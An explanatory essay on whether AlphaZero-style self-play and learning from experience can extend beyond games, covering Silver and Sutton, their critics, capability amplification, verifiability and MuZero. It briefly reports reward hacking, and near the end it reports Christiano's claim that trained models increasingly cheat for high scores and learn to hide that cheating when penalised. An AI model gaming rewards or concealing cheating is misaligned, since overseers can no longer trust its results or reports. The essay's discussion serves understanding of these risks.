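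Silver and Sutton propose that the reward should also be learned. A second neural network would combine measurements from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into one number, which serves as the reward. Suppose that a user asks to get fitter, and the network at first rewards steps walked and hours slept. After a month the user complains of exhaustion and a sore knee. The training procedure treats this complaint as feedback on the reward network, which then gives less weight to steps. The agent learns from thousands of measurements, while the user only has to comment occasionally. Silver and Sutton write that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

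This would help with *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It wouldn't remove the problem, because users can only complain about what they notice, and Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Experiments are needed to show how well agents learn from measured rewards in practice.

Feedback also tends to arrive later outside games. A Go program gets its result within minutes, or within seconds during training, and only the moves affect it. An exam result arrives months after the lessons and also depends on the student's sleep, their other teachers and the difficulty of the exam. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, updating their value estimates before the final outcome is known. They also want agents to build a *world model*, a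 learned model that predicts the consequences of an action, including the reward. A health assistant could then compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast by predicting the user's heart rate and sleep after each. The agent would use its world model as AlphaZero's tree search used the rules of the game, but the model's predictions would sometimes be wrong and the agent would have to keep correcting them.

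### Why the gap might close now

AlphaZero came out in 2017, so anyone who thinks its method carries over to open domains has to explain why it did not do so sooner. By then or soon afterwards, reinforcement learning had mastered backgammon, poker, StarCraft II and many other games, as well as a few practical tasks such as data-centre cooling. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these systems "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. Simulated problems were closed and had one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many goals that seem badly defined. Language models offered a way round the gap, since human text contains examples of almost every kind of task, and most of the field moved to them. In Silver and Sutton's view, the field gained breadth but lost the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover things for themselves.

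They expected this to change for two reasons. Companies had begun to release agents that operate a computer as a person does, with a screen, mouse and keyboard, which gave a learning system a huge range of actions to try and consequences to observe. Reinforcement learning had also begun to work on open-ended reasoning, as in AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1 model, which learned to solve problems by trial and error.

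Both developments, however, used systems that had already learned from people. R1 began as a base model pre-trained on human text, and so did the agents that use computers. These examples are good evidence that trial and error can take a system beyond its human examples, but not that a system could have started without them. The paper mostly makes the weaker claim, since it says that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience and talks of building on today's technology. Silver has still used the stronger precedent in public. In Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?*, a podcast from the same month, he cited AlphaGo and AlphaZero as systems that surpassed people without prior human knowledge, although the original AlphaGo had learned from human games. In the abstract of a talk that November, *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) called the transition away from human data "inevitable".

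### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that takes the stronger claim literally. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of the venture capital firm Sequoia, which co-led the company's first funding round, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company wants to build what Silver calls a *superlearner*, a system that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. It would learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests simulated environments.

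Investors have put a lot of money behind this idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round (the first stage of venture funding) at the time. The state-owned British Business Bank contributed $20 million, and Nvidia and Google also invested. In June the company chose Google's cloud service for its computing power. By September it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II.

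However, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described the company in June as having "grand ambitions and no product", and no trained system, paper or demonstration from it had made the news by December 2026. A company less than a year past its first funding round might reasonably have no results yet, but the evidence for starting without human data still comes from games.

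Huang and Lin's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. They write that removing human games and learning only through self-play raised it from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Master also started from human games, and its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a gap of about 360 points. If AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185, Master's was around 4,800, so Master achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the gain came from better networks and more training, and removing the human games can explain at most the rest.

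Sutton has meanwhile co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". This seems to conflict with the idea of a superlearner that learns in an artificial world. So the two people who wrote the best-known case for learning from experience appear to disagree about where that experience should come from.

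### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's and Silver's arguments can be put together as one. The game results directly support the first four premises, at least for games:

1. A system that only imitates people will not get far beyond them.
2. A system can generate its own training data, and the data can keep improving as the system does.
3. If the reward comes from results instead of human opinion, the system can find strategies that people have missed.
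4. A system can start without human knowledge and rediscover what it needs much faster than people did.

The remaining premises extrapolate from games to everything else:

5. Other fields have enough measurable signals, and developers can combine them into a reward that matches what people want.
6. Agents can get enough experience in those fields, from the world or from a simulation, at an acceptable cost.
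7. One system can learn many fields this way, although AlphaZero needed a newly trained network for each game.
8. AI research is one of the fields where the method works.

If all eight premises are true, a shortage of human text wouldn't stop AI progress or an intelligence explosion. Many developers start with human text, so they don't need the fourth premise. Ineffable Intelligence does need it, and outside games it is the most doubtful of the four. Two Go programs that play at random still finish their games, and one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. A program that types random characters will almost never write working code. There are about 10^39 possible lines of 20 characters, and nearly all of them earn the same reward of zero. Designers could build a world where the tasks start easy and get harder, but they would need human knowledge to decide which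 tasks lead to which skills.

The step to an intelligence explosion also depends on speed, about which Yudkowsky disagrees with Silver and Sutton. Yudkowsky expects a fast enough thinker to need little time to learn what people learned by observation. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however clever its designer, and that waiting for such results "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". This delay would matter less in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. In his November abstract, Silver cited DiscoRL, a DeepMind system that he says found reinforcement learning algorithms better than any designed by people. This is the closest his case comes to direct evidence for the eighth premise, but someone still had to choose the tasks used to compare the algorithms.

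## The case that the result belongs to closed games

Critics of this reasoning accept that AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi without human games, but they doubt that this shows much about medicine, engineering or conversation. They have several objections, which people often run together, though answering one may not answer the others. Some critics think that broad ability takes many methods and that AlphaZero added only one. Others argue that most real problems have no final score, that DeepMind built more knowledge into its programs than it claimed, or that skill gained through unlimited practice at one task is poor evidence of intelligence. Another objection is that in language, what people have written is itself what a system has to learn.

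### One more tool

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in 2017 that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. A sorting algorithm can order a million names faster than any clerk, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, can predict better than people do. Each tool works in many fields, yet all of them together had come nowhere near general intelligence. Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed for general intelligence.

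Hanson reasoned from experience with software. Programmers have had good simple tools for decades, but they still solve most problems by combining those tools in complicated ways, and they spend much of their effort managing the complications. A payroll system contains a sorting algorithm, but also thousands of rules about tax, overtime and leave. Hanson inferred that an AI system with broad abilities would need a similar mass of detail. He accepted that an economy run by AI might grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world across the full range of economic tasks.

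If Hanson is right, each field, including law and medicine, will need its own components. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

The best reply to this argument is that a single language model can draft a contract, explain a chemical reaction and write a program. In the debate recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky says OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero have a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thinks neither is as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but each beats chimpanzees at a wide variety of tasks with a much simpler design than a brain.

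Too little time has passed to disprove Hanson's estimate of centuries, but he seems to have been wrong that breadth requires many hand-built parts. He may still have been right that it requires a mass of detail. Language models store that detail in billions of parameters instead of program code, and it came from human writing. A model can answer questions about overtime rules because people wrote about them. Language models therefore weaken Hanson's argument, but they don't support the claim that machines can do without human data. His doubt that one team would race ahead has also held up so far, since several companies have built models of similar ability.

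### Problems that come with a goal

Another objection concerns the *objective function*, the formula that sets the reward for each outcome. Chess players agree on who won, and a poker program can count its winnings. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing" and doubts that AlphaZero's ideas will generalise easily.

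The article's example is a self-driving car. It should deliver its passenger promptly to the right place, obey every law and give proper weight to human life when it is unsure what will happen. To train the car by reward, somebody has to combine these goals into a single number, deciding, for instance, how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a cyclist. If they get the number wrong, more training makes the car better at pursuing the wrong goal.

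Domingos also mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people. By his account, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do this, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. Some users had set out to teach Tay abuse, so the objective wasn't the only cause, but a better objective would have made their work harder.

Games also tend to let players see everything and to allow perfect simulation. Critics often mention these features together with a clear goal, but they are separate. Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet the program Libratus beat four professionals over 20 days in January 2017 and finished $1.7 million ahead, so hidden information alone doesn't prevent learning by self-play. A computer can simulate a sandbox building game exactly, but the game has no definition of winning. A drug trial may have a clear goal, such as the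 number of patients alive after five years, and still be impossible to simulate.

If the objective argument is right, AlphaZero's method should spread to problems whose goals someone can write down and stall elsewhere. One reply is that people can convey a goal without a formula, by rating answers or correcting a learned reward. These techniques work, but they depend on human judgements, which are also human data. Domingos's point then becomes a claim about how much human data a system needs after it stops learning from text. The other reply is that a large share of valuable work, including much of programming, already has a usable test of success.

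### What DeepMind built in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, attacks the claim that AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. DeepMind's paper described the program as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist, writes the abilities of any system as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for its built-in algorithms, r for its built-in ways of representing things, k for its built-in knowledge and e for its experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting parameters in response to reward. Everything else would come from e.

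Besides the rules and the tree search, DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point on the board, so that a shape learned in one place is recognisable in another. Marcus counts the use of the Go board's symmetry as human knowledge too. Ten of the paper's 17 authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and another was Fan Hui, the former European champion.

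Marcus compared this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It was not given the rules and used no tree search. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure and illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

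Open domains may therefore need different built-in machinery for each kind of task. Marcus suggested tree search for board games, operations on grammatical trees for language, geometry for understanding three-dimensional scenes, and a grasp of other people's minds for forming alliances. He thought AlphaZero's machinery would probably be enough for other deterministic two-player games in which both sides see everything, and less useful the more a task differed from those games.

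Marcus is right about the phrase "tabula rasa", but the phrase matters less than he suggests. Nothing in his list is a record of human play. Tree search contains no facts about Go, and the same procedure works for chess. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. If a few general methods cover many fields, engineers only have to build them once, which would be a modest human contribution compared with trillions of words of text.

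His predictions about games also fared poorly. He expected that one system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero, which DeepMind presented the following year, learned 57 Atari games as well as Go, chess and shogi, as the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points out. MuZero needed no built-in rules for its search, but it kept the tree search, so Marcus may still be right about how much tree search contributes. However, QZero became a strong amateur at Go without tree search.

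Marcus also noted that AlphaZero couldn't switch to another board size, or play to lose, without new training. KataGo can play on several board sizes, but only because Wu trained it on them. A person who learns Go on a small board can start playing on a large one right away.

### Skill bought with practice

Chollet (2019) discusses that difference between people and programs in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that someone who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine, which may have reached the same skill by a method that would be useless for anything else. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

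Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill either by building in knowledge or by supplying practice. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of video game situations, each with a suitable action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With enough stored situations it can play as well as anyone likes, but adding more will never help it do anything else. Self-play can supply unlimited practice, so Chollet regards a superhuman score in a game as almost no evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

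His main example is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top professionals, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

But the stored-situations program is a poor model of AlphaGo Zero. Even 29 million games cover only a tiny fraction of the legal positions, so the network must have found patterns that apply to positions it had never seen. Chollet can accept this, since he distinguishes handling new cases of a familiar task from learning an unfamiliar one. Even within Go, this generalization has gaps. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The program was otherwise weak at Go, but it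 won by leading KataGo into unusual positions that it misjudged.

If Chollet is right, the method should work where practice is plentiful and fail where it is hard to get or where the situations keep changing. He cites a study in which 30 million driving situations were too few to teach a network to drive by imitation. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the same difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He had taken a nearly perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014, and eleven years later he still thought the job was far from done. In his experience, getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, because the remaining failures are increasingly rare.

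Some people dispute Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker likes the idea but doubts that it covers everything we mean by intelligence. On whether AI progress will stall, a better and more practical reply is that nobody needs to decide whether a system is intelligent if companies can buy enough skill at the tasks that matter. If practice were cheap, a program that needed a million years of it to become an excellent chip designer would still design excellent chips.

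Chollet's argument then applies only to work that changes too often for practice to help. Research may be such work, since a solved problem is rarely worth solving again. Chollet holds that no single skill demonstrates intelligence, except the skill of learning many different new tasks.

### When the human record is the subject

If every book about Go disappeared, people could eventually work out good play again from the rules. AlphaZero did something like this when it rediscovered the most popular chess openings. Nobody could recover English if every trace of it were lost, because the meaning of a word depends only on how people use it. Learning English therefore requires human data, which in Go is only a shortcut.

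An isolated group of adults who spent a year playing noughts and crosses would end up playing as everyone else does, because worse strategies lose. A village cut off for several centuries would end up with its own dialect, because no rule of language penalises a speaker who changes a vowel or gives an old word a new sense, as long as the neighbours do the same. A language model that learned from conversations with itself would be like the village. Its small departures from ordinary usage in one round would become its training data in the next, and they could accumulate until people no longer understood it.

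The same worry applies to beliefs. People who discuss a question only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme in their opinions, partly because nearly all the arguments they hear support those opinions. A model talking to itself has only the arguments it began with. It might notice contradictions and usefully become more consistent, but consistency can also spread a mistake to everything that follows from it. If this argument is right, talking to copies of itself will improve a model only where something outside the conversation can show that it is wrong.

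Karpathy is sometimes cited on this side, and he shares its view of games. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reposted, he calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe" and finds it difficult to see what the equivalent would be in the messiness of reality. According to the online account *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, the essay dates from 1 October 2025 and responds to an interview with Sutton. Later that month, he said on the podcast that language models did not yet have an equivalent of self-play, but he expected one to exist and suggested that one model could invent harder and harder problems for another to solve. He attributed the delay to the immaturity of current models, which he compared to schoolchildren, and did not claim that language rules out self-play.

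Sutton answers that human language is the wrong target. In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that reinforcement learning is about understanding the world, while language models are about mimicking people. If so, it doesn't matter whether a system drifts away from human writing as long as it gets better at predicting what happens. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a model could hardly imitate trillions of words without learning a good deal about the world.

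The drift argument is therefore strong against learning from talk alone, but much weaker against practice that produces results to learn from, such as writing a program and running it. It is still a problem for a system that starts with no human text. Such a system might understand tides or proteins very well, but it would have to learn from people what they were asking it to do.

### How the forecasts of 2018 turned out

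In 2018, Quanta Magazine and Marcus both named specific problems and guessed what it would take to solve them. AI systems have since made great progress on each of the five below.

| Problem | Expectation in 2018 | What happened | Human contribution to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Beyond AI for the time being | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of players in 2019 | Recorded human games |
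| Protein folding | A program might train itself as if playing a game | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most test structures accurately in 2020 | Structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment |
| Conversation | Chatbots might learn by talking to themselves | OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 | Human text and human ratings |
| Grammar | Systems would probably need built-in operations on grammatical trees | Language models write grammatically without them | Trillions of words of human text |
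| Diplomacy, a board game of alliances | Systems would need to understand other minds | Meta's Cicero played at a human level in 2022 | Human games and messages |

The sceptics clearly underestimated how soon these problems would be solved. But Marcus is right that machines need far more examples than children do to learn new words. The largest training sets contain many thousands of times more words than any child hears. He could also claim some support from Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning component.

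The breakthroughs in dialogue systems and protein folding came mainly from data that people had written or measured, not from the methods optimists had suggested. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, had told Quanta that self-play might help train dialogue systems, and the same article mentions DeepMind's hope that techniques like AlphaZero's would help with protein folding. Chollet's 2019 remark that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games is now out of date, but the exceptions are problems that DeepMind could turn into games with exact rules. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaProof looks for formal proofs.

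None of this proves that the five systems in the table needed human data. Developers already had it, and using it was usually the quickest way to build a working system, so they had little reason to test how far they could get without it.

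## The case for human text first and self-generated practice after

The original AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from records of their games, then improved by playing against itself. Some researchers think AlphaGo, not AlphaZero, is the right model for language systems. In their view, a system should get its breadth, including its grasp of what people mean and want, from human text, and then improve by practising on tasks whose results a program can check. A shortage of text would then limit pre-training but not the rest of training.

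### What imitation contributes

A program can't learn from practice until some of its attempts succeed, and one that types random characters would practically never succeed. Suppose that a base model, which has read a great deal of code, solves a programming problem in 2% of its attempts. In 200 attempts it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A test suite picks out the successes, and training makes solutions like them more likely. Once the model solves this problem most of the time, it can move on to one it used to fail almost every time.

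Human text therefore only has to raise the model's success rate far enough above zero for practice to begin, even if the model is not yet an expert. Today's base models already succeed often enough in many fields.

Human text may also help a system choose what to practise. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says open-ended AI is key to achieving superintelligence* describes a 2024 paper on systems that generate their own challenges. AlphaGo kept finding new strategies, but only within Go. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with billions of possible tasks, and POET, which trains agents in environments that change along with them, both eventually stopped producing anything new. So self-generated practice can also stop producing anything new if designers have fixed the world in which it takes place. The researchers expected language models trained on a fixed body of text to plateau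 as well. They proposed that a language model use what it had learned from people to guide the search for worthwhile new tasks, while reinforcement learning supplied the practice.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this approach in *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He accepted that developers had nearly used up the text on the internet, but thought models learned from it inefficiently. He compared pre-training to skimming a difficult maths textbook at high speed, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks them over, discusses them with friends, and tries the exercises until they make sense. He argued that a model that could study like the student would learn much more from the same pages.

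Aschenbrenner also pointed to AlphaGo, which first imitated human experts and then surpassed them by playing against itself. He thought that finding an equivalent of self-play for language models was the way past the data shortage and, eventually, past human ability. Although he gave a date, he also wrote that the shortage made his forecast much more uncertain and that progress might stall.

His argument challenges the data-exhaustion objection's claim that AI researchers can't help because they can't make people write more. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists expect AI systems that are good at programming and AI research to generate synthetic data and practice environments for their successors. But human developers would have to supply the text and practice for the first automated researchers, so automated research can't explain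 how AI reaches that point.

The large gains from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in how well the base model predicts text, support Aschenbrenner's main point. It is less clear that pre-training and practice are independent, since Pachocki linked OpenAI's advances in mathematics to a better base model. If better base models also learn more from practice, a stall in pre-training would slow the gains from practice too, but the published figures cover too few models to tell whether they do.

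### A slow process that teaches a fast one

AlphaZero's network learned from a tree search that played better than the network did alone. Language models would need a similar slow process that gives better answers than they give directly. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, described a general method within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication. A slow procedure calls a fast model many times and combines the results into a better answer than the model would give in one call, a step he calls *capability amplification*. Training then teaches the fast model to give the better answer directly. Because the slow procedure relies on the fast model, the procedure also improves and produces better answers for the next round of training.

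In AlphaGo Zero, the slow procedure was 1,600 steps of tree search. For other fields, Christiano suggested thinking for longer or splitting a question into parts. Developers can also let a model make many attempts and keep the best.

| Slow process | Why it can beat a quick answer | What the fast model then learns |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The model writes out its steps and can go back when it notices a mistake | To reach the same conclusion in fewer steps |
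| Many attempts | One try in 200 may succeed where a single try usually fails | To produce the successful kind of attempt first time |
| Several copies working together | Each copy handles one part of the question or looks for errors in another's work | To answer the whole question alone |

Suppose a model answers the three parts of a question in separate calls, then combines the answers in a fourth. If training works perfectly, one call can then do the work of four. Each further round multiplies this by four, so after five rounds one call does the work of 1,024 original calls. But errors also accumulate. If each call is right 95% of the time and the final answer needs all four to be right, it will be right only 81% of the time. If that is worse than asking the model once, training on these answers would make the model worse.

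Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and co-led MuZero at DeepMind before co-founding the start-up ReflectionAI, describes the same cycle in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. A developer takes a model, adds planning or search to get better behaviour, and trains the model to imitate that behaviour. He thinks this is how language models can keep improving after human text runs out. He also thinks the internet has plenty of text but little in which someone explains their reasoning in detail, which practice could supply.

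Antonoglou adds that models have collapsed when they simply trained on whatever they produced. The slow process has to be better than the fast one, and there has to be a way to tell that it is. AlphaGo used its value network and the results of its games for this. For a language model, Antonoglou expects a learned judge or the model's own feedback to serve the same purpose.

Antonoglou's account of AlphaGo's mistakes is encouraging for this view. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo misjudged Lee's 78th move and lost. The team then collected similar mistakes into a benchmark and tried several remedies. A larger network with a new design and more self-play worked best, and this required no more games by human experts. Antonoglou says that the blind spots disappeared, which is probably too strong, since a weak program later found a way to beat KataGo. He also says that agents built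 on language models are far less reliable than the Go programs, and may do something amazing once in ten tries and fail in the other nine.

Part of the difference is how much feedback training provides. Introducing *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel notes that tree search suggests a better action at every move. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model may have only one result for judging more than 100,000 tokens. If the answer is right, training reinforces the useful and pointless steps alike. Keeping the best of many attempts therefore gives much cruder feedback than AlphaZero's search.

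### What keeps the cycle honest

Christiano intended capability amplification as a way to make AI safer without writing a reward that captures what people want. He hoped that a model with good intentions would keep them when it thought for longer, so that repeating the cycle would make it both more capable and more trustworthy. He didn't expect this of tree search, which would pursue a simple goal in the real world whatever the consequences. Yudkowsky made the same comparison, calling AlphaGo Zero's training "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification".

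Commenters on Christiano's post pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's estimates from drifting away from reality, but a model that answers its own sub-questions has no such result to learn from. One reply accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, adds that people judge a Go program on a single scale, so they rarely separate how capable it is from whether it has the right goal. The two can differ in a question-answering system, because a more capable system may also be better at defending a wrong answer.

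Amplification therefore works best where a checker can reject bad answers. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalizes this into the *verifier's law*, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions, which Go meets far better than a new diet does.

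| Wei's condition | A game of Go | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The rules decide who won | People weigh health, cost and pleasure differently |
| Checking takes seconds | A program scores the final board almost instantly | Health effects may take years to appear |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Thousands of games can run in parallel | Each trial needs its own volunteers |
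| The result closely tracks quality | The score is exact | Exercise, income and genes also affect health |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Win rates over many games rank the players | Small differences need very large trials |

Wei gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", that takes a moment to propose and years to test. An essay may also take longer to fact-check than to write. People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key for a maths competition, or thorough tests for a programming problem, in advance. The same tests can be used to check any number of attempts, so an hour spent writing them may produce far more training data than an hour spent writing text. The amount people write then no longer limits how much a model can practise.

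Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Wei concedes that such a system can "overfit" to a single problem, but argues that this doesn't matter when the problem is unsolved and the answer valuable.

Wei's evidence for the law is mainly that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks they can't check, so this record can't show that those tasks are harder to learn. Language models also write good letters and summaries, though no exact checker exists for either, because they learned from the many that people had written. Ease of checking is therefore a better guide to how much a model can gain from practice than to what it can do overall.

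### How far checking reaches

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a recent essay from Google DeepMind, also emphasises checking. It discusses how AI might progress from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which would outperform large groups of experts. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on the essay, Genewein treats the scarcity of good data as an obstacle to one of four routes, building ever larger models. He mentions AlphaZero under another route, AI that improves itself, but warns that errors in evaluating results could stop this process or make the system worse. He considers fields with automatic checks, such as mathematical proof, especially important. The technical paper behind the essay predicts that high-quality text will run out this decade, according to Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026).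 Genewein's argument fits the middle view, but it starts from AI that has already reached human level, so it barely addresses whether practice can get AI there.

The weak point of the middle view is that a model can practise only tasks whose results can be checked. If it can practise programming but not diplomacy, it will become superhuman at programming and remain near the level of its human examples at diplomacy. Wei expects such a "jagged edge". *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he predicts no single "fast takeoff" because rates of improvement vary so much between tasks.

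Training on checkable tasks can also go wrong. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. He still expects AI to automate AI research much as it has automated mathematics, so he doesn't think this problem will stop progress.

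The three views of AlphaZero therefore disagree on several questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Can AI practise cheaply outside games?** If a simulator can stand in for most of the world, Silver's hopes look reasonable. If only software is cheap to practise on, progress will be very uneven.
2. **Can a learned judge replace a checker?** If training against one mostly teaches a model to fool it, the middle view covers only tasks with reliable tests.
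3. **Does self-play still work without two sides and a clear winner?** Most work has neither.
4. **Can models set their own problems, and do the skills carry over?** Success without any human text would support the strongest claims for AlphaZero. Skills that stay within the practised tasks would support the sceptics.
5. **How far does practice go with a near-perfect checker?** Mathematics has one. If progress stalls even there, something other than checking is holding AI back.
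6. **How much of AI research can a program check?** An intelligence explosion needs AI to improve at this work in particular, and being superhuman at Go or at proofs may not be enough.

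## Whether open domains can be simulated, and what practice costs

The rules of each game gave AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero a perfect simulator, which they used to generate whole games to learn from and to try out moves in tree search without playing them. They used it far more for search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations before every move of the 4.9 million games in its three-day run. At about 200 moves a game, it examined about 1.6 trillion positions to choose roughly a billion moves.

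Outside games, a learner can often practise but can rarely undo an action. A doctor learns something by giving a patient a drug and watching the effect, but she can't return the patient to the previous day and try a different drug. A method that needs only practice would therefore suit many more fields than one that also needs a simulator it can rewind.

### MuZero

DeepMind built such a method two years after AlphaZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does but learns for itself what its moves lead to. It has three learned functions:

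1. **The representation function** turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari video games they are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
2. **The dynamics function** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. It does the work that the rules did in AlphaZero's search.
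3. **The prediction function** takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for a board position.

To train them, the procedure picks a position from a recorded game and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that the program really took. At each of the six points, counting the starting position, it compares three predictions with what the record shows. The loss is

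l = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the six points. The first term compares the predicted reward r with the reward u that the game gave. The other two compare the value v and the policy p with the same targets as in AlphaZero's loss, which in board games are the final result z and the search's probabilities π. Training adjusts all three functions together.

This loss doesn't require the hidden state to look like a board. If a chess player moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, the model only needs to predict that the position has become worse and that taking the knight is now a likely reply, and it can do this without recording where the pawn stands.

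The table shows which uses of the rules MuZero removed.

| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move that the search is considering | Rules | Learned |
| The legal moves further down the search tree | Rules | Learned, since the network soon stops predicting moves that never occur |
| The end of the game within the search | Rules | Learned, and the search may run on past the end |
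| The legal moves in the position on the board | Rules | Rules |
| The position after a move that the program plays | Rules | Rules |
| The final result | Rules | Rules |

MuZero therefore doesn't need a simulator that it can rewind, but it still needs an environment where it can play millions of games and always get the correct result. The claim that MuZero learned Go "without the rules" is true only of its search, because every training game was played in a program that applied the rules exactly.

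In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength while using less computation per position. Its learned model also worked well in searches of ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training. MuZero beat the best earlier program on 42 of 57 Atari games, but searching ahead helped less there than in Go. More search improved its scores only slightly up to about 100 simulations, and not at all beyond that. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. If so, searching with a learned model may help even less in messier settings, though a network already trained on the search's results can play well without searching.

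In 2022, DeepMind used MuZero to choose compression settings for YouTube videos, which shrank the files by about 4% on average with no loss of quality. Because a video encoder is itself a program, MuZero could practise on the actual encoder as easily as on a game.

### What millions of attempts cost

AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in training, so a game of 200 moves took about 80 seconds. Played one after another, its 4.9 million games would have taken about 12 years. DeepMind finished them in three days, so it must have run around 1,500 games at a time.

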